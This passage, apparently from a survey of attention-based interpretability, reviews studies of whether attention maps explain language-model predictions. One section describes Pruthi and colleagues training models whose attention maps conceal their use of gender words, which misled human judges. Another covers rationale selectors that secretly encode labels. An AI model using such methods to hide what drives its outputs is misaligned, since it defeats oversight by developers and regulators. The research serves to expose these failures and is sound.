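where a is the adversary, b is the ordinary model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of weights differ. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to find one set of parameters that works for every text. The table shows the best-scoring adversaries with an average JSD above 0.4.

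| Dataset | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | Average TVD between outputs | Average JSD between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Models can therefore make similar predictions with quite different attention. Making the attention diverge further hurt performance more on some datasets than on others. On IMDB, an adversary reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.615 and still had an F1 score of 0.905, while on Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

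Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think choosing weights separately for each text greatly exaggerated how easy it is. For a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

The IMDB adversary scored 0.905, so it could still tell good reviews from bad ones, but the simple model scored only 0.700 when given the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the lower score as a sign that adversarial weights lose something that ordinary training had learned. However, the adversary's encoder may have moved the evidence to positions whose own words mean little, and the adversary's weights may correctly show which positions it averaged. The simple model has no encoder, so it can't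 use information stored this way.

A deeper problem with using the adversary to judge the original model is that the two models may work differently. Both attention maps could then be faithful, each to its own model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that Jain and Wallace look for different explanations of similar decisions on a single text, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, as the example of sorting algorithms showed.

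### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note that nobody would ever see the weights in Jain and Wallace's search as explanations, because the model doesn't produce them. To avoid this problem, they trained models whose real attention maps are misleading.

They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

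penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when the total attention on the forbidden words is 0.5, and 0.01 when the total is 0.01. The penalty discourages attention to these words but doesn't stop the model from using them.

In the main task, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues made gender even more useful for the prediction by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. The table shows results for an LSTM with λ = 1. The accuracy without the forbidden words comes from a separate model that never had access to them.

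| Task | Forbidden words | Accuracy without them | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on them | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | gender words | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | gender words | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.01% |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | the whole review | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 61.0% | 0.07% |
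| Admission from a reference letter | rank and percentile | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 74.2% | under 0.01% |

The first two rows are the clearest, because the models kept the accuracy that the gender words made possible while their maps showed almost no attention to those words. The method worked less well in the other two. On reference letters, the penalised model was no more accurate than one without the forbidden words, so it may really have stopped using them. On sentiment, the LSTM lost much of its accuracy, although BERT kept about 91% with almost no attention on the review.

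Pruthi and colleagues also traced how information from the gender words still reached the prediction. In the LSTM, the recurrent encoder copies it to neighbouring positions. When they set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, the LSTM still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies. A model without an encoder fell to about 50%, so it must have used the tiny weights that remained. Training had made the embeddings of gender words much longer to compensate. An attention step adds up vectors multiplied by their weights, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 200 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 4, but a heat map shows only the weights.

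#### Tasks that depend on attention

Pruthi and colleagues also included tasks that produce a sequence, where attention usually matters more than in text classification. In one, the model has to reverse a list of tokens, so the researchers know which input token determines each output token.

| Attention | Reversal, accuracy | Reversal, attention on the correct token | English to German, BLEU | English to German, attention on the matching words |
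|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 94.1% | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Equal weights | 88.1% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 27.6% | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 99.8% | 0.01% | 20.6 | 1.1% |

Equal weights reduced performance, so attention did help with these tasks. Yet the model with the larger penalty reversed lists almost perfectly with hardly any attention on the correct token. Depending on the random seed, its attention was either off by one or two positions or entirely on the first hidden state. So even when attention helps with a task, its map may not show where the information came from. In translation, however, hiding the match between words with the larger penalty did reduce quality.

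#### How people judged the maps

Three graduate students who didn't know about the research looked at attention maps for 50 examples from each of three surgeon-or-physician models and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. After each set, they rated how well the highlighted words captured what influenced the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlighted words |
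|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised by Pruthi and colleagues | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate, which they couldn't have achieved without using gender words. The students distrusted the maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method because those maps usually highlighted a single uninformative word. The penalised model's maps still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", which made them far more convincing.

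The study is small, and it doesn't establish which individual predictions relied on gender. Gender words raised accuracy by about three percentage points, so many biographies probably contained enough other evidence for the same label. Some of the "no" answers may therefore have been right. But the students didn't suspect gender in any of the 50 examples, although it clearly affected the model's behaviour overall.

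These results don't show that attention weights conceal which words an ordinary model uses. Gender words made up only 6.5% of the tokens in these biographies but received half of the ordinary model's attention, and the students noticed. An honest developer who looked at those weights would have found the bias. Pruthi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a developer who wants to mislead a regulator. They argue that even if ordinary weights are informative, a reader would need to know how the developer trained the model before trusting them.

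### Which claims survive

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends first on whether a user wants a faithful explanation or a plausible one. Changing the weights tests faithfulness. Someone who wants only a plausible reason for a label can still use attention maps, but would have to ask people whether they find the maps plausible. The risk is that a map can be plausible because it leaves out the word that matters, like the penalised model's map that the students trusted.

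Attention weights are still faithful in a limited sense, because they are the numbers the model used to average its hidden states, even if alternative weights would give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this partial transparency. However, it applies only to positions in one layer, and most readers of a heat map want to know about words and the final prediction.

The claim that highly weighted words caused the prediction needs separate evidence for each model. Attention can affect an answer. *Beyond Visual Memory*, a 2026 paper, studied models that reason about images in internal steps before answering. Researchers removed those steps and changed only how the model spread its attention over the image when it answered. This restored some of the answers the model had lost, but even an ideal spread recovered only 49% to 60% of them. Such an effect shows that the answer depends on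 the weights, but not what the weights do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and testing the predictions that follow.

Jain and Wallace's results show that an attention map can't be treated as the only possible account of a prediction, at least in recurrent classifiers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly concludes that observing an attention pattern doesn't prove the pattern was necessary. But being the only possible account is a demanding standard, and no method that highlights one sufficient set of words can meet it when a text contains redundant evidence.

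The clearest mistake in interpreting attention weights is to conclude that a word with low attention had no influence on the prediction. This inference fails in models trained to mislead, and ordinary models also have the encoder that makes this possible. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender would learn more by swapping the gender words in a few hundred biographies and counting how many predictions change than by examining attention weights.

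## Reading attention in transformers and large language models

Most experiments that changed attention weights used classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Current language models are transformers, which compute attention in every layer and process its output further, so neither side's results from the 2019 dispute transfer directly to them.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text produces 144 attention maps. At position i, a head computes

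o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. The head computes the value vector v_j by multiplying the hidden state at position j by matrices learned in training. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the existing hidden state at position i, an addition called a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the result.

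Because of the residual connections, a position keeps its own content even if no head attends to it, so a weight of zero doesn't remove a word, unlike in Serrano and Smith's classifiers. Changing the weights in one layer also changes the hidden states from which later layers compute their own weights, which couldn't happen in Jain and Wallace's single-layer models. Value vectors differ in length and direction, so two positions with the same weight can affect o_i very differently.

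### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction for layers and residual connections. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights W, and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position keeping its own content:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout then multiplies the tables of all the layers together. Suppose a text has two tokens, A and B. In the first layer, A gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to B, while B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, B gives only 0.1 to A, so A seems to have little influence on B in a heat map of that layer. After the correction, B gives 0.05 to A and 0.95 to itself in the second layer. In the first layer, the corrected weight on A is 0.8 at position A and 0.4 at position B. Rollout therefore gives A a share of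 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.42 in B.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token to the output. The table shows the average rank correlation between last-layer scores and two other measures of importance. Blank-out, a version of leave-one-out, replaces each word with the token for unknown words.

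| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT on film reviews, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Raw attention in the verb model's first layer correlated at 0.69 with blank-out, almost as high as rollout. Positions haven't yet exchanged information in that layer, which supports the view that mixing between positions makes later maps hard to read. But rollout's improvement almost disappeared on DistilBERT, so the method is far from a general solution. It also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

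Rollout is also biased toward the first token in decoder-only models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps all the credit that reaches it. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer, rollout from the third token gives the first two 0.17 each. After two layers, it gives them 0.32 and 0.24, and after 32 layers the first token has more than 99.9% of the credit. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying either method to a decoder.

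### Value-weighted attention

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for the size of the value vectors. Their measure, value-weighted attention, is the length of the vector that a position actually adds to the head's output:

size_ij = a_ij |v_j|

The correction matters most for tokens that carry little meaning. BERT marks the end of each passage with a separator token. Earlier work found that many heads attend strongly to this token, yet changing that attention barely affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the value vectors on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. For separators, the attention weight and the length of the value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended strongly to a separator usually took very little from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary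 tokens.

BERT also appears to limit the influence of common words by giving them shorter value vectors. A word's rarity correlated strongly with the length of its value vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06), so an attention map alone would not show this. In a German-to-English translation model, value-weighted attention also matched words with their translations more accurately than raw attention did.

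These results show that raw weights misstate how much each position contributes to a head's output. They don't show that value-weighted attention identifies the words behind a prediction, because this measure describes one head's output, not what later layers do with it. It also leaves out the direction of each contribution, so it can't show whether two positions reinforce each other or cancel out.

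### Attention sinks

In large language models, the token that attracts attention without contributing much is usually the first one. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. The survey uses the term "attention sink" only for tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information.

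A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. If no position is relevant and a head gives each of five positions a score of −10, the softmax still gives each a weight of 0.2. The weights can't all be zero, but the head's output can be close to zero if most of the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found such a vector at the first token. That token's key, which is compared with later positions' queries to compute attention scores, is also short, but it gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

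Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, investigated why the first position becomes a sink. They counted a head as having a sink at a position if later tokens gave that position more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Changing the signal that encodes the first token's position had little effect: in Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads with a sink at the first token went from 92% to 91%. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token always must, the share of heads with a sink at the 16th token rose from 0.1% to 74%. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, although in Mistral-7B the share rose only from 4% to 15%. The special token that many models place at the start of a text also attracted attention, even when the researchers moved it to the middle.

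Sinks may do more than absorb spare attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop the model from mixing too much information between positions, which could make the hidden states too alike. *BOS Summary* (2026) contrasts the view that sinks are a way to do nothing with recent evidence that, in models that process images and text, they carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes. If that is right, dropping the first token from a heat map and rescaling the other weights may remove something the model uses.

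### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine the attention weight with both the length and the direction of the value vector:

c_ij = a_ij × (|v_j| / |o_i|) × cos(o_i, v_j)

The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions of all positions add up to 1, as attention weights do, but a contribution can be negative. In models with many heads, Cunningham and Cirone usually replace o_i with the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so that a head with little effect on the layer gets small scores.

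Suppose a head attends to a sink and one word, and that each value vector is a single number:

| | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 29% |
| Word | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Sink with opposite sign | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 | −67% |
| Word | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 167% |

In the top two rows, the output is 0.28, and most of it comes from the word despite its low attention weight. In the bottom two rows, the sink's contribution offsets part of the word's, so the output is 0.12. Value-weighted attention is 0.08 for the sink and 0.20 for the word in both cases, so it does not distinguish between them.

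The percentages are correct but hard to interpret when the weighted values nearly cancel, because they are shares of an output close to zero. If the weights in the second case were 0.9 and 0.1, the output would be 0.01 and the contributions −900% and 1,000%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for 14% of the contribution. The paper gives identical figures for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which may be a copying error. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 24%. Because contributions can be negative, a low average may result from large positive and negative effects that partly cancel out.

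Cunningham and Cirone found that sinks behave more like the second case in the table. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, whereas the other tokens' vectors had an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. They argue that many small weights on ordinary words would otherwise add up to a noticeable push in the direction those words share, and that the sink cancels it. The model became steadily worse at predicting text as they shrank the sink's value vector to zero, which is evidence that the sink has a function.

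If the sink subtracts from the output, more attention to it doesn't always make the output smaller in magnitude. For example, if the sink's value is −0.1 and the other value is 1, the output is zero when the sink has about 91% of the attention and −0.1 when it has all of it. Cunningham and Cirone observed the same pattern in Llama, where the output was smallest at a sink weight clearly below 1.

### Removing tokens by attention or by contribution

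To test whether contribution weights identify important tokens, Cunningham and Cirone scored each token in each head by its average contribution to all later positions. They ranked tokens by the absolute size of this contribution and, for comparison, by raw attention, value-weighted attention, and value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, following the logic of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

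The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu). They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For Llama, they also measured accuracy on three other tasks, which were exam questions (MMLU), pronoun puzzles (Winogrande) and yes/no questions (BoolQ). The plotted results include a fourth task, Lambada.

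Raw attention did worst. Weighting by the values helped, dividing by the length of the output helped slightly more, and taking direction into account brought the largest improvement. Contribution weights did best across the models and both sets of texts, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B on web pages. On the downstream tasks, the model kept its normal accuracy at higher rates of removal when tokens were removed based on contribution weights.

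Cunningham and Cirone identified sink tokens as those whose vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the special starting token's. For their main results they never removed sinks, because they wanted to measure which tokens matter for their meaning. The comparison therefore covers only how each method ranks the remaining tokens. It is still informative, because raw attention did worst even with the token that distorts it most left out of the ranking.

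In an appendix, the researchers allowed sinks to be removed. Removing the tokens with the most raw attention made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. Raw attention therefore did very well on the paper's own measure, comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-ranked tokens does more damage. Contribution weights gave a low rank to a token that the model couldn't do without. Cunningham and Cirone nevertheless interpret the collapse as a failure of raw attention, since it ranks meaningless tokens first.

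Someone studying attention has good reason to exclude sinks when looking for the words of a prompt that supplied the content of an answer, but can't exclude them when looking for the tokens the model needs to work. The model's collapse without its sink may also be misleading, because removing the sink puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

The test also suits contribution weights because they measure how much each value vector adds to a layer's output, and the test deletes value vectors. As with recurrent classifiers, a high score for a position doesn't establish that the word there was important. The experiments compare only attention-based measures, so they don't show whether contribution weights are more faithful than gradient-based scores or AttnLRP, which follow the computation through to the model's output.

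### When attention moves and behaviour does not

If low attention to part of a prompt causes an error, increasing that attention should correct the error. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words and punctuation, which they thought might help a model carry context across a sentence. They added a bonus of up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in every head. The largest bonus raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%.

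GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly when the relevant word was up to about 30 tokens away and got slightly worse at longer distances, so the net effect was near zero. Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive matters less. The evidence is weaker at long distances, because the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions away.

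Results are similar for models that answer questions about images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) moved attention from sinks to the rest of the image. Attention to the part of the image the question was about rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) is more favourable to attention as a cause. It attributes these models' tendency to answer "yes" to an attention imbalance involving the system prompt, and tests this hypothesis by moving all attention from that prompt to the image and the user's text.

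Shifting attention towards an instruction can also improve how well a model follows it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several such methods, including PASTA, which in selected heads reduces attention to everything except the instruction, and SpotLight, which guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention in all heads. These successes fit the formula for a head's output, in which a larger weight amplifies whatever the value vector contains. The amplification helps only if the vector pushes towards the right answer. But an improvement after boosting doesn't prove that the model originally failed because its attention to the instruction was too low.

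Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked for such a difference in attention directly. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is ___" in one word and instructed it not to use the obvious answer. In 624 of 2,500 cases, its most likely answer contained the forbidden word anyway. The table compares failures and successes on prompts where the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time without that instruction. The last two rows show how much two parts of the final layer raised or lowered the forbidden word's logit.

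| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention to the question | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Effect of attention on the logit | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Effect of the feed-forward network on the logit | +12.4 | +9.7 |

The attention weights were nearly the same in successes and failures, but attention's contribution to the output suppressed the forbidden word more strongly in successes. The feed-forward network's contribution, which attention maps don't show, differed even more.

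The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Someone who looked only at the failures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that mentioning the word had prompted the model to use it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives an example in which a model obeyed a user's instruction over a conflicting one with higher priority, and its attention was concentrated on the user's instruction. As Rana's figures show, such a pattern needs to be compared with cases in which the model behaved correctly.

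Rana also copied internal states from a run without the instruction into a run with it. Replacing the whole hidden state at the position where the answer begins raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successful cases. Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The study covers one model and averages attention over all the heads in a layer, so it could have missed a few heads with very different weights. The model may also have attended to the instruction at earlier positions, which these measurements leave out.

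### Heads that do what their attention suggests

Attention has been more reliable when researchers use it to find heads with a particular function and then test those heads by disabling them (ablation). In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One hidden sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

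Wu and colleagues counted a head as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was writing. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token answer had a retrieval score of 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. The researchers called these retrieval heads and found them in all four model families they studied.

Disabling about 50 of the highest-scoring heads, or 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the retrieval test below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers, such as going to the beach. Disabling the heads had little effect on questions that Mistral-7B could answer directly from memory, so the damage was specific to finding information in the text.

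In intact models, retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token when the model invented an answer. In another kind of error, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. Here the attention pattern helps explain what went wrong, because ablation had already shown what the heads do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, extended the method to models that read images and text. A model can answer from a chart without copying any words, so they scored each head by how much attention the tokens of the question gave to the evidence. They subtracted the attention that the same evidence received when the question was only "N/A", which removes attention that has nothing to do with the question. They then disabled the top 5% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on questions about long documents:

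| Test | All heads active | Random heads disabled | Retrieval heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) | 48.2% | 32.2% | 5.7% |
| Slides (SlideVQA) | 71.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |

Disabling random heads also lowered the scores considerably, so part of the drop comes from damaging the model in any way. To separate out this general damage, Li and colleagues blocked only the paths from the evidence to the question and the answer, leaving the rest of each head's computation intact. Performance on the retrieval tests still fell substantially, which is strong evidence that these heads carry the information their attention maps suggest.

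Unlike a heat map of one prediction, these studies identify a head's function from many examples in which the researchers know where the evidence is, then test that function by intervention. Even so, a head with a clear attention pattern isn't necessarily important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes some heads that models can do without even though their patterns are easy to interpret, and others that models need even though their patterns are obscure.

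Ablation also has weaknesses. Setting a head's output to zero raises the out-of-distribution objection again, so some researchers substitute the head's average output instead. A head may serve several functions, and disabling it then damages all of them. Other heads can also compensate for a disabled one, so a small effect is weak evidence that the head did nothing.

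## Models that select part of the input as their rationale

A model can use a word that its attention map barely marks, because even a small weight lets information through. Extractive rationale models are meant to avoid this problem. One part of the model selects a few words of the input, and another part makes the prediction from those words alone.

### The selector and the predictor

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes an early version of this design that predicts the ratings in beer reviews. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept. Sampling from these probabilities produces a mask z, where z_t is 1 if word t is kept and 0 otherwise. The predictor then predicts a rating ŷ from the kept words alone. Both parts are trained together on reviews and their true ratings y, without any rationales marked by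 people.

For a single rating, the training minimises

cost(z) = (ŷ − y)² + λ1 Σ_t z_t + λ2 Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the prediction loss. The second counts the kept words, and the third counts how often the selection starts or stops, so a phrase has a lower penalty than the same number of scattered words. With λ1 = 0.0003 and λ2 = 0.0006, values in the range that Lei and colleagues used, a four-word phrase in the middle of a review has a penalty of 4 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0024. Four separate words have a penalty of 4 × 0.0003 + 8 × 0.0006 = 0.0060. For comparison, a predictor that read whole reviews had an average squared error of 0.0087.

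### Training with discrete choices

Neural networks learn from gradients, but a slight change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the cost of that mask gives the selector no gradient to follow. The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly. However, a review of 145 words, the average length in this dataset, has more than 10⁴³ possible masks. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks and estimated the gradient as the average of

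cost(z) × ∇ log p(z | x)

Following this estimate makes high-loss masks less likely. Luo and colleagues note that the method, called REINFORCE, is needed because the mask isn't differentiable. It uses only the total loss for each mask, so if a mask keeps "fantastic" and nine useless words, the estimate doesn't distinguish the useful word from the other nine. Separating them takes many samples, which makes training unstable.

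Later models made the mask differentiable. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes the usual technique, Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g to the selector's logit ℓ for a word and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + g) / τ))

If ℓ + g is 1.5, m is 0.82 when the temperature τ is 1 and 0.999 when τ is 0.2. Since m changes smoothly with ℓ, the predictor's gradient can pass through the mask to the selector. But a mask of 0.1 still lets a tenth of a word's embedding through, so developers have to round the mask to 0 or 1 to hide the dropped words completely.

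*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) avoids passing gradients through the mask at all. Its method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute an importance score for every word.
2. Turn the scores into a selection, either by keeping the highest-scoring words or by training a second model to imitate such a selection.
3. Train a new classifier on the selected words only.

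The scores can come from any method, including attention weights. Accuracy need not fall much. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a FRESH classifier that used DeepLIFT scores reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for a model that read the full text.

### Selections that encode the label

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* argues that FRESH rationales are faithful to the final classifier even if the importance scores don't accurately describe the first classifier. In a narrow sense, this is true of any selector and predictor, because the predictor receives only the selected words and the other words can't affect it directly. But the selector receives the whole input, and its choice of words can itself carry information.

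Suppose that almost every film review contains both "the" and "a". A selector could learn to recognise the sentiment of the whole review, then keep "the" if the review is positive and "a" if it is negative. The predictor would learn to treat "the" as positive and "a" as negative. If the selector recognises the sentiment 90% of the time, the predictor is right 90% of the time. The penalties favour this code, because they are lower for one word than for a phrase that expresses the sentiment, such as "not what I expected". A user who sees "the" highlighted learns nothing about why the model classified the review as positive.

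In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that such codes can be the best solution to the training objective. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, a jointly trained selector with a length penalty keeps at most one feature at the optimum. When they allowed L2X, a joint method, to keep one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. One pixel's brightness contains very little information about the digit, but the predictor can use the pixel's position to infer which digit the selector recognised.

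A code in text can look more like a sensible rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that Lei and colleagues' design, when trained on descriptions of a beer's appearance, tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these descriptions begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% from the full text. These results suggest a code but don't prove there was one, because a beer's colour may also help predict its rating.

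The selector can also use part of the input without including it in the rationale. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may be the best evidence about a patient's risk if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be the best if it is normal. A selector could read the troponin value, show the predictor only the relevant image, and leave troponin out of every rationale. In artificial datasets where one feature determined which others mattered, three methods that train the selector and predictor jointly selected that feature only 24% to 62% of the time.

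FRESH doesn't train its selector to help the final classifier, so training doesn't reward the selector for developing a code. The selection can still leak the label by accident, as masks can in retraining tests of saliency maps, because the importance scores depend on the label that the first classifier predicted. The high score on Yelp therefore doesn't prove that the selected words were sufficient by themselves.

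### Detecting and reducing the code

One check is to train another model on the words that the selector left out. In the example with "the" and "a", words such as "fantastic" are still in the unselected text, so this complement predictor would be about as accurate as a model that read the whole review. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* makes the complement predictor an adversary during training by adding a term to the selector's cost:

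max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

Here L_p is the predictor's loss on the selected words, L_c is the complement predictor's loss on the rest, and h is a margin. The term is zero only when L_c exceeds L_p by at least h, so the selector has to move the evidence into the rationale.

The researchers also tried giving the selector the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. This helps the selector find relevant words, but also makes it easier to encode the label in the choice of words. The table shows the results on beer appearance. Rationales averaged about eight words, and a model that read the full text had an accuracy of 87.1%.

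| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that also receives the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the fourth row, the predictor was almost as accurate as a model with the full text, but so was a model that read only what the selector had left out. The adversary lowered the accuracy of that second model by 12 percentage points and the predictor's by less than two. A lot of evidence still remained outside the rationale, because the second model was well above the 50% or so that guessing between two balanced labels would give.

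Low accuracy on the unselected words shows that the rationale contains most of the evidence, but not that the predictor used that evidence. A selector could keep "fantastic" along with a comma that signals the label, and the predictor could use only the comma.

Jethani and colleagues' check, EVAL-X, tests the selected features more directly. They train an evaluator on inputs from which they have removed features at random, regardless of the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. In the film-review example, it would see "the" equally often in positive and negative reviews, and its accuracy on the selector's one-word rationales would be about 50%. Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor in the same way, which forces the selector to choose features that are informative in themselves. These are the results on handwritten digits:

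| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another joint method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so L2X's pixels were nearly useless without the code. The evaluator's training images kept about half of their features, so some of its errors may come from how different a single-pixel input is from those images. But a single pixel couldn't identify a digit in any case. The difference would be a bigger problem for text, where a rationale of five or ten words might be informative but still look very different from a review with half its words missing.

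### Comparing rationales with human highlights

Researchers often judge rationales by comparing them with words that people marked as evidence. ERASER, the benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also includes datasets with these annotations. Suppose annotators marked four words and a model selected three, two of which were among the four. Precision is 2/3 and recall 2/4, so the F1 score for individual words is 0.57. ERASER also divides the number of shared words by the number that the annotators or the model selected, which gives 2/5 = 0.4 here. It counts a phrase as found only if this figure is above 0.5.

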